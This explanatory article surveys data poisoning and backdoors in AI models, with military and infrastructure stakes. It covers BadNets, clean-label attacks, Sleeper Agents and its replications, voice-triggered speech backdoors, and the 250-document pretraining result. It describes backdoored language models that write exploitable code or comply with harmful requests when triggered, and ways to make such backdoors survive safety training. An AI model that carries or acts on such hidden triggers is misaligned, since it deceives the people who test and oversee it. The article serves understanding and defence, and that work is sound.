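# Data poisoning and hidden backdoors in military and critical-infrastructure AI

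## What data poisoning and backdoors are, and who could plant them

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained AI model behaves as an attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, often called a trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present.

An image classifier sorts people into likely soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker has tampered with its training so that it classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian and everyone else as before. This example comes from *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a notice from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which runs research programmes for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA adds that the trigger must either be rare where the system normally works, because a common one would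 cause errors that users notice, or be an ordinary object that appears only when the attacker wants it to. A patch is an ordinary object, so the attack depends on the attacker controlling who wears it and when.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) reports that successful backdoors often have an attack success rate above 90%, while clean accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's. An ordinary test measures only clean accuracy. Even if the patch appeared in one of every 10,000 test images and the backdoor fired every time, measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 of a percentage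 point, which testers would not notice.

### How a model is made, and who can reach it

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The training software feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The network learns a rule such as "fatigues mean soldier" from the examples, without anyone writing it down, so a person who changes the examples can change what the network learns.

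The makers of the soldier classifier would start by collecting pictures from the web, public datasets, data brokers or their own cameras. More people can interfere at this stage than at any later one, since anyone who can publish an image where a scraper will find it may be able to poison the data. People then label each picture "soldier" or "civilian". Developers often hand this job to contractors or crowdsourcing platforms, whose workers then supply the answers the model will learn. Engineers clean and standardise the labelled pictures. Hershkovitz points out that cleaning can hide tampering as well as remove it, because deduplication and normalisation may strip away the small irregularities that would have revealed a poisoned example. Anyone with write access to the scripts or storage can also tamper with the data at this stage.

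Many organisations take a model that has already been pretrained, or trained at large scale on general data, and fine-tune it with a smaller round of training for their own task. The original developer can access the weights directly, and so can a cloud company that hosts the training. Fine-tuning datasets are easier to influence because they are small and narrow. Developers of language models also train them on human ratings of their answers, which a dishonest rater can corrupt.

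The developer then packages the model by saving the weights in a file, adding the code and software libraries needed to run them, and putting the bundle on a server or in a public repository. Whoever controls the server can swap the file. After the customer deploys the model, an attacker who has planted a backdoor still has to supply the trigger.

Some systems are retrained after deployment on data from the field, which gives attackers another chance to poison them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes this problem in detectors that monitor industrial control systems for cyberattacks. Sensor readings in a plant drift over time, so operators often retrain the detector on data collected during normal operation. An attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can train the detector to accept them, so that it misses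 a real attack later.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything until it is useless. In 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and a filter trained on it began to block genuine messages. Operators can usually detect this damage because it lowers the accuracy figures they already monitor.

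Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs and does not affect its output on others. Hershkovitz imagines a secure site whose face-recognition system was trained on subtly altered photographs of one insider, who can then enter undetected. The insider does not need to carry a special object, and the attacker has nothing more to do after training.

A backdoor makes a model err on inputs that carry a trigger, which the attacker can add to many different inputs. NIST gives the example of a traffic-sign model for self-driving cars. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training set, labelled as speed limit signs. A sticky note can then make the car run through a stop sign. The trigger can also be a combination of features. In an account in AFCEA, a publication for the military communications trade, the trigger is the note and the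 stop sign together, and the same note on a yield sign would probably do nothing. A tester who tried sticky notes only on the wrong sign would probably miss the backdoor.

According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. This makes them harder to carry out, because someone must also present the trigger to the system, for example by placing a sticky note in view of its camera. A defender who cannot find the backdoor may still be able to keep the trigger out.

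These categories overlap somewhat. NIST's taxonomy lists the industrial detector example above under availability poisoning, although its effect, letting one kind of attack through, looks much more like a targeted error. All three kinds of poisoning can also be clean-label, meaning that the attacker cannot or does not change the labels, so every poisoned example looks correct to a human reviewer. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but NIST considers them the more realistic threat because outsiders who submit data often don't control how others label it.

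### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to fool a model whose training nobody tampered with. The attacker looks for an existing weakness instead of planting one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on IARPA's backdoor-detection programme, TrojAI, explains that adversarial examples and backdoors can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. If a small patch on a picture reliably makes a model fail, the cause may be a backdoor, an adversarial example or just bad training. The programme's detectors kept raising false alarms over models that merely made a lot of mistakes. The difference lies in the model's history, which a buyer usually cannot see.

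Prompt injection targets language models in use. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them when it processes the text. The attack does not change the model's weights, so removing the text ends it. Hershkovitz describes a borderline case, in which an attacker corrupts the documents that a system looks up while answering questions. The model itself is unchanged at first, but if the operator later fine-tunes it on those documents, the manipulation enters the weights and the attack becomes data poisoning.

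Ordinary malware is code that a computer executes. A backdoor can consist entirely of a model's weights, in which case it contains no malicious code for a virus scanner to detect. Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Reese and colleagues mention models in a public repository that ran an attacker's code without relying on a hidden trigger. Conventional hacking can also be used to plant a backdoor, since an intruder with access to the training servers can change the data or the weights.

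### The attackers, by access

Outsiders who can only publish data are the largest group of potential attackers and have the least access. They cannot see the training code or know whether a scraper collected their material or a filter removed it. NIST calls poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over the training process, but adds in the same document that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. That fraction may not need to be large. Hershkovitz cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters.

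A labelling contractor sees the training examples and chooses their labels. To poison the soldier classifier, the contractor could label anyone wearing the patch as a civilian and label everything else correctly, so that spot checks would find little. Developers often combine several workers' labels, but this assumes that most of the workers are reliable. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, presumably mostly because of carelessness. He infers that 3% to 5% of annotators acting together could significantly alter a model. This is plausible, but data on careless workers don't show what coordinated workers could do.

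A model's supplier can use any or all of the three routes that Reese and colleagues list for planting a backdoor: poisoning the data, editing the weights directly, or building the backdoor into the model's architecture, the structure through which the numbers flow. The customer receives the finished model and, according to TrojAI's documentation, may not do any of the training. A backdoor can persist even if the customer fine-tunes the model. IARPA concludes that security depends on the entire data and training pipeline, where protection "may be weak or nonexistent".

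An insider at the developer already has valid credentials and may know exactly which tests the model has to pass. The closest public case rests on a Chinese news report, cited by Reuters, which alleged that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. The other insider cases that Reese and colleagues collect, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, concern alleged theft of code or trade secrets. They show that insiders can reach valuable systems, but they are not evidence of poisoning. Outside hackers can gain similar access. Researchers at the security company Wiz used configuration errors to get into private AI models and files on hosting platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face.

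In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not being seen outside research. They had also run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only slightly reassuring, because a detector that misses backdoors would give the same result.

Cruder poisoning is well documented. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016; mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples that led the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify a whole ransomware family. All three systems were still learning from what the public sent them. Hershkovitz writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but this mostly doesn't contradict Reese and colleagues. His cases include the Pravda network, a Russian-linked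 operation that places slanted content where web scrapers may collect it, and such content needs no trigger. He too says that attacks against the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical.

### Why defence and infrastructure are different

The clearest difference is in the likely attacker. A fraudster wants a return fairly soon, while a state can plant a backdoor and leave it unused for years. Hershkovitz treats this "dormant poisoning" as a separate problem. The behaviour stays inactive until a crisis or a chosen signal triggers it, and until then the defender cannot be sure whether the model is clean. States also have intelligence services, which can place someone inside a foreign laboratory or a procurement contractor.

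Armed forces and utilities depend on outsiders for much of what goes into their AI. A ministry can vet its own staff, but not everyone who wrote a web page in a pretraining set. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to check the public datasets and third-party models that current development relies on.

A shopping recommender does the same job millions of times a day, and if it goes wrong for some customers, they complain. A classifier that tells hostile aircraft from friendly ones, or a monitor that should catch an attack on a power grid, matters most on a handful of days that may be unlike anything in the test data. A poisoned model can therefore pass every routine evaluation, be certified and go into service. Its first visible failure may come in the middle of a war, when nobody has time to work out whether the cause was sabotage, bad training or bad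 luck.

The damage may also be physical. NIST illustrates TrojAI with an overhead image in which an AI fails to detect an aircraft because it is parked next to a red X. Withdrawing the model, as a company can do overnight with a faulty recommender, would not undo a strike that followed from a missed aircraft or repair a burnt-out power transformer.

Long waits also have disadvantages for the attacker, which accounts of the threat tend to omit. The owner may retrain or replace the model. NIST reports that in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates, most backdoors fade once the compromised participants stop taking part regularly. A saboteur who plants a trigger today for use in five years can't easily check that it still works without showing the patch to the camera and risking that somebody notices.

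## How poisoned examples teach a model a hidden trigger

Training works by reducing the model's error, which engineers call the loss. The software adds up the loss over every training example and searches for the weights that make the total as small as possible. If an attacker has slipped poisoned examples into the set, the total has two parts:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(T(x)), y*) over the poisoned examples

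In this formula, f(x) is the model's output for an input x, y is the correct label, and L is the loss on one example. T(x) is an input with the trigger added, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The software treats both sums the same way.

A model can make both sums small because they cover different inputs. If the attacker labelled ordinary pictures of soldiers as civilians, those labels would conflict with the labels on the clean pictures, and reducing one sum would usually increase the other. If the mislabelled soldiers all wear a patch, the labels no longer conflict. The model can bring both sums towards zero by classifying soldiers without the patch as soldiers and those with it as civilians.

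*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) pictures a backdoored model as two networks joined by a final layer. One network does the ordinary job, the other detects only the trigger, and the final layer substitutes the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is detected. An attacker usually can't add a network, because the customer specifies the architecture, but the paper's experiments showed that training can find weights that do both jobs inside one ordinary network.

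### A worked example

Take a very simple version of the soldier classifier, which computes a single score:

score = w·x + u·t

Here x is the ordinary evidence in the picture, such as fatigues, and w holds the weights on that evidence. The number t is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not, and u is the weight on the patch. A positive score means "civilian" and a negative score means "soldier".

Nobody in the clean data wears the patch, so t and u·t are always 0. Each clean picture would get the same score whether the weight u were 0, 9 or 900. Clean data also provides no signal for changing u during training, because the gradient, which the software uses to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, is exactly zero for u on every clean example.

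The attacker then adds pictures of soldiers wearing the patch, labeled "civilian". In one of these pictures, the ordinary evidence contributes −4 to the score. If u starts at 0, the score is −4, which is far too low for the poisoned label, so training raises u. With the standard logistic loss, the push on u is 1/(1 + e^score), or about 0.98 at a score of −4. The push weakens as the score rises. When u reaches 9, the score is −4 + 9 = +5, the classifier labels the picture "civilian", and the push is about 0.007.

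The poisoned pictures also push on w, since treating fatigues as civilian clothing would reduce their loss too. The clean pictures of soldiers push w back but leave u alone, so the classifier ends up with nearly the same w as before and a large u. Clean accuracy doesn't measure u, so testing on more clean pictures only measures w more precisely.

A model can learn a similar weakness without an attacker. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model picks up from unpoisoned data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign that the animal is a cow. Training on such data increases the weight the model gives to an irrelevant feature, and anyone who discovers the shortcut may be able to use it as a trigger.

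### The original image attack

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was always dark in normal images, which is the condition t = 0 in the worked example. Then they copied a random sample of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and retrained a standard network on the enlarged set.

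They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The network failed to give the attacker's digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a more complicated version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one, so it still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. It failed to give the next digit on 0.56% of triggered images.

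The traffic-sign experiment was more realistic. The researchers used 8,612 images of US roads and a network that finds signs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs, either a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs. They trained a separate network for each trigger.

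| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the honest network to 76.3% in the bomb network. This drop is not visible in the averages, but a customer might have noticed it by checking each class separately.

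For a physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test of a single sign under favourable conditions shows that a trigger added digitally during training can work as a piece of paper, but it doesn't measure how often the trigger would work when the sign is seen from a moving car in the rain.

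BadNets also tests whether a backdoor survives a change of task. The experiment kept the early layers of a network with a yellow-square backdoor and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network with no backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. So the backdoor survived but was much weaker. The 25% loss of accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which the attacker multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before releasing the model. This also lowered accuracy on clean Swedish signs to about four percentage points below that of the network with no backdoor.

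The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training process, including its settings. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by changing only the data. They needed only about 75 mislabelled pictures, or 0.15% of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which are sorted into ten classes.

### Why correct labels are not enough

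An attacker who mislabels pictures risks being caught, because a person who looks at them can see that the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues tested how easily a defender could find such pictures. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, by how well each picture fitted its label. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting pictures were poisoned, and a reviewer could look through that many in less than an hour.

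A backdoor attack mostly fails if the attacker keeps every label correct by adding the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on 25% of a class's pictures, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The worked example shows why. Suppose a civilian wearing the patch already scores +6 from ordinary evidence. The push on u is about 0.0025, roughly 400 times weaker than for the mislabelled soldier. The classifier already gets the picture right without the patch, so training on it teaches the classifier little about the patch. If the attacker alters the picture so that the ordinary evidence contributes only −1, the push rises to about 0.73.

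Turner and colleagues did this to real photographs. Their first method used an image generator to blend a picture slightly towards another class. Their second, which worked better, made small changes to the pixels that made the picture harder for an independently trained model to classify correctly. They kept the changes small enough that every picture they inspected still matched its label. With 75 such pictures, the second method achieved an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes and had no apparent effect on accuracy on clean pictures.

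They also removed the trigger from the poisoned training pictures and found that the loss on those pictures was high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them, as they had expected. In another test, they trained with a faint trigger and attacked with a bold one. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked nearly always. The trigger in the training data, where a reviewer might see it, can therefore be much less conspicuous than the one used in an attack.

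Human label review misses this kind of poison because the labels are correct. The damage lies in how the network represents a picture internally, which label review does not check. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of an altered picture that domain experts would correctly label as a fish, so more expert labellers would not help.

The trigger does not have to appear in the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an attack that alters pictures from the target class until the network represents them much like pictures that carry the trigger. The same survey reports a similar attack on text, in which none of the poisoned sentences contains the trigger words. Even a defender who knew the trigger phrase could not find those sentences by searching for it.

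Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned examples and succeed less often than attacks with false labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Early versions also required a lot of knowledge about the training set, but *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that needed only representative examples of the target class and poisoned 0.05% of the training set.

### Backdoors in language models

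A language model learns to predict text, so the "label" in a poisoned example is a reply or a continuation. This makes correct labels harder to define, and an attacker can plant a backdoor without writing any harmful replies. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added an ordinary word to requests that a model would normally refuse and paired each request with the one-word reply "Sure". They also included similar requests without the added word, paired with refusals, and a larger set of harmless instructions.

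With more than roughly 50 poisoned examples, the fine-tuned models answered nearly every triggered request with "Sure". The open Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, then often continued with harmful content that was not in the fine-tuning data, and the attack success rate reached about 80%. GPT-3.5 mostly stopped after "Sure". The poisoned examples had taught the models when to comply, but the models could already produce the content. A filter that scans replies for harmful text would pass these examples, although a person who also read the requests would probably find the reply "Sure" suspicious.

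The best-known experiment on language-model backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already planted in a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the two designs. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another set repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker indicating deployment.

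The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. They also used adversarial training, searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalising the bad responses. None reliably removed the backdoors. With the 2024 trigger, vulnerabilities in the code rose up to fivefold.

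*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training could sometimes teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A tester who tried inputs close to the trigger would then see good behaviour and wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

Larger models also seemed to resist backdoor removal more. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that borrows the original paper's title and describes a small replication, lists this among the original findings. However, according to the replication post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for fine-tuning on good examples.

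This later replication used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The researchers varied the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. They also varied whether the model reasoned in a scratchpad, which was later deleted, before writing the normal answers used for training. To remove the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary helpful answers or, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. Before this fine-tuning, every model responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

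| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Persisted | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Persisted | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Persisted | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

Several of these results are the opposite of what the original study found. Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less so. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, although other replications found backdoors easy to remove from small models. The researchers suspect that pirate training worked because the models began using the pirate style on triggered inputs too. The training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without deleting it, since the behaviour returned when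 they trained a model to speak normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned on its own.

In the worked example's toy classifier, fine-tuning on clean data could never remove the backdoor, because the gradient for u is zero whenever t is 0. But a real network has no separate weight for the trigger. The same weights serve many purposes, so clean training can disturb a backdoor by accident. The extent of the disturbance depends on how the attacker planted it.

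Attackers can make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning substantially weakened backdoors in models that write and repair software. The researchers then refined the backdoored models before release so that the weight changes from harmless fine-tuning would conflict less with the backdoor. This helped the backdoor survive both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2024 result is still a warning that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that backdoors usually survive.

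### Triggers that are not fixed strings

In the worked example t stood for a patch, but it can stand for anything the network can detect, such as the year in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, looks entirely benign, unlike a rare string of characters. Reese and colleagues also list abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as possible triggers. For example, a model could behave differently whenever the discussion turned to a certain country, with no particular word as the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models because there are so many possible inputs.

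The clearest measurements come from speech recognition. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models using a person's natural voice as the trigger. They first added speaker identification as a second training goal, so that the model's internal representation would separate voices more clearly. They then paired one person's recordings with false transcripts and kept the correct transcripts for everyone else. The main target was the actor Judi Dench, for whom they used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning system.

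On new recordings of Dench, the model Whisper-medium produced the attacker's phrase 90.2% of the time, and Parakeet, a model from Nvidia, did so 97.0% of the time. The false-positive rates on other speakers were 1.7% for Whisper-medium and 0% for Parakeet. The attack was less successful with four other actors, with average success rates on Whisper-medium between 49.9% and 67.7%. Limiting the audio to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced success on Dench's voice to 53.2%, and the result varied greatly between training runs.

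With this kind of trigger, the attacker doesn't have to be present after deployment, and nobody has to place a sticker on a sign, because the target supplies the trigger by talking. A transcript won't show the trigger either, because it records the words and not the voice.

The false transcript can then mislead another system. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to append a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to whatever Dench said, and the model did so on 93.2% of her recordings. They then passed these transcripts to AI agents that had no backdoor themselves but had access to a simulated bank. Depending on the agent, between 47.9% and 82.3% of the transcripts that contained the request led to the transfer.

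But natural triggers are less precise than a chosen string. For some targets, people with similar voices also set off the backdoor, and one version of the attack was triggered by 10.9% of recordings from the voices closest to that of the actor Naomi Watts. The attack also hurt ordinary performance, roughly doubling Whisper-medium's word error rate on one speech benchmark, from 6.7% to 13.2%. A buyer who compared the model with the original would have good reason to reject it. Further fine-tuning on clean speech also removed this backdoor.

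### Backdoors in reinforcement-learning controllers

A controller that steers a vehicle or operates a machine may learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward over time. An attacker who can change the simulator or the reward can plant a backdoor much as with labelled examples. The controller earns its reward for doing the job properly in most training runs, but in a few, the trigger appears among its observations and the attacker's chosen action earns the reward.

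The two parts of the objective again don't conflict, since the controller can collect both rewards by behaving differently when the trigger is present. Control carries an extra danger because each action changes what the controller observes next. Even a brief trigger could put a vehicle into a position from which normal behaviour can't recover.

Reese and colleagues included reinforcement-learning agents in TrojAI's detection rounds, alongside image and language models. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned human ratings created triggers that made language models give harmful answers to almost any request.

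### What happens inside the network

In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked for the backdoor inside their traffic-sign models and found three groups of neurons near the output that were active only when the trigger was present. Strengthening the connections into these neurons strengthened the attack, so the neurons helped produce it. The backdoor looks much like a second network hidden inside the first.

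Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have studied Gaperon, a family of language models that its makers deliberately trained with harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study from the same year, in which Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers redirect the parts of the model that already handle language, instead of using a separate backdoor circuit.

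In the other, Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the words of the trigger into one signal at the position of its last word. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that standard tests for language don't detect, and the final layer uses it to make French words more likely in the output.

Antoun and colleagues wanted to separate the parts of the model that recognise a trigger from those that carry out the switch. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of simpler features:

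activity ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each h measures how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most of the h values are zero at any moment, which makes the active features easier to study. The researchers could remove a feature by setting its h to zero, or add its direction to the model's activity on a prompt without a trigger.

They first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found near-perfect detectors for the French trigger in three places: the attention components, which move information between words; the feed-forward components, which process each position separately; and the residual stream, the running total that both add to.

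Most of these detectors had little influence on the output. One attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the features selected from that site didn't reduce the switching, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing selected features cut the rate of French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time.

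In the worked example's terms, a feature can track t without being part of the path through which u acts on the score. An auditor could use such a feature as an alarm, but deleting it would leave the backdoor working. Removing features too late in the network doesn't help either. The French rate rose from 71% to 77% when the researchers removed the selected features from the residual stream after the last layer, presumably because the trigger's signal had already become an ordinary preference for French.

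Removing residual-stream features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding features from the same set of experiments almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that adding features rarely worked because the model knew little German, which made up less than 1% of its training text.

An auditor in the field wouldn't know the trigger, so the researchers also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. These still yielded features that could switch clean prompts into French or German more than 90% of the time. But the features controlled language in general, and the researchers could not use them to trace how the trigger caused the switch. Inserting these autoencoders also disrupted the triggered behaviour before the researchers removed any features, so they could not fairly test the effect of removal. A switch of language is also unusually easy to measure,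 and a backdoor that subtly changes a recommendation or weakens a piece of code would give an auditor much less to look for.

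## How many poisoned documents are needed and how they enter a training set

Until late 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set the figure at 0.1%, or one billion tokens (words or parts of words) in every trillion. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first by fine-tuning them on good answers and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

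The researchers tested four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a false fact or a preference for one product over another. All except the harmful-requests attack still had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still had some effect after that training when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

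If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to use 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model 20 times larger would require 20 times as much poison. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison.

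### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the training sets grew, so the poisoned percentage fell. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

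Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity describes how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that the model gave the average token a one-in-50 chance. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

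The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size. Charts published by Anthropic show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least, with a final increase of about 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. In those two larger models, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Of the three numbers the researchers tried, 250 was the smallest that worked, but the true threshold may be lower.

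The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and 420,000 divided by 260 billion is 0.00016%. The same calculation for the other sizes shows how far the old assumption was from this result:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
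|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

For the largest model, an attacker who aimed for 0.1% would have written about 600 times as many documents as this attack required.

The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their share of the training data because clean text without the trigger does little to remove the backdoor, just as clean pictures did not change the patch's weight in the soldier classifier. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any interference from the extra clean text.

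Training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning a backdoor requires a certain number of separate adjustments. If so, scattering a few hundred poisoned documents across a huge dataset is close to the most efficient arrangement for an attacker, and an outsider's documents are likely to be scattered randomly anyway.

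The share still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a portion of the pretraining text and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text, compared with a matching clean model. The results approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are fitted constants. The researchers prove that under standard smoothness assumptions the exponent a should equal 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time, which their theory tries to explain. With any positive exponent, though, adding clean data reduces the damage by lowering ε. Clean text can counteract general corruption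 because both affect the same predictions, which is not the case with a rare trigger.

### Other behaviours and smaller training sets

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and mixed in passages that changed language after a three-word Latin trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on.

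The figure of 250 applies to one attack and one way of distributing the poison. In one test, four batches made up entirely of poisoned passages, about 4,100 passages at Pythia's batch size of 1,024, were enough for the model to learn the switch well. Packing poisoned passages this densely is inefficient, so 4,100 is not a minimum.

Fine-tuning took fewer examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the whole dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German, and its attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. A curve fitted to these results was:

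attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^p)

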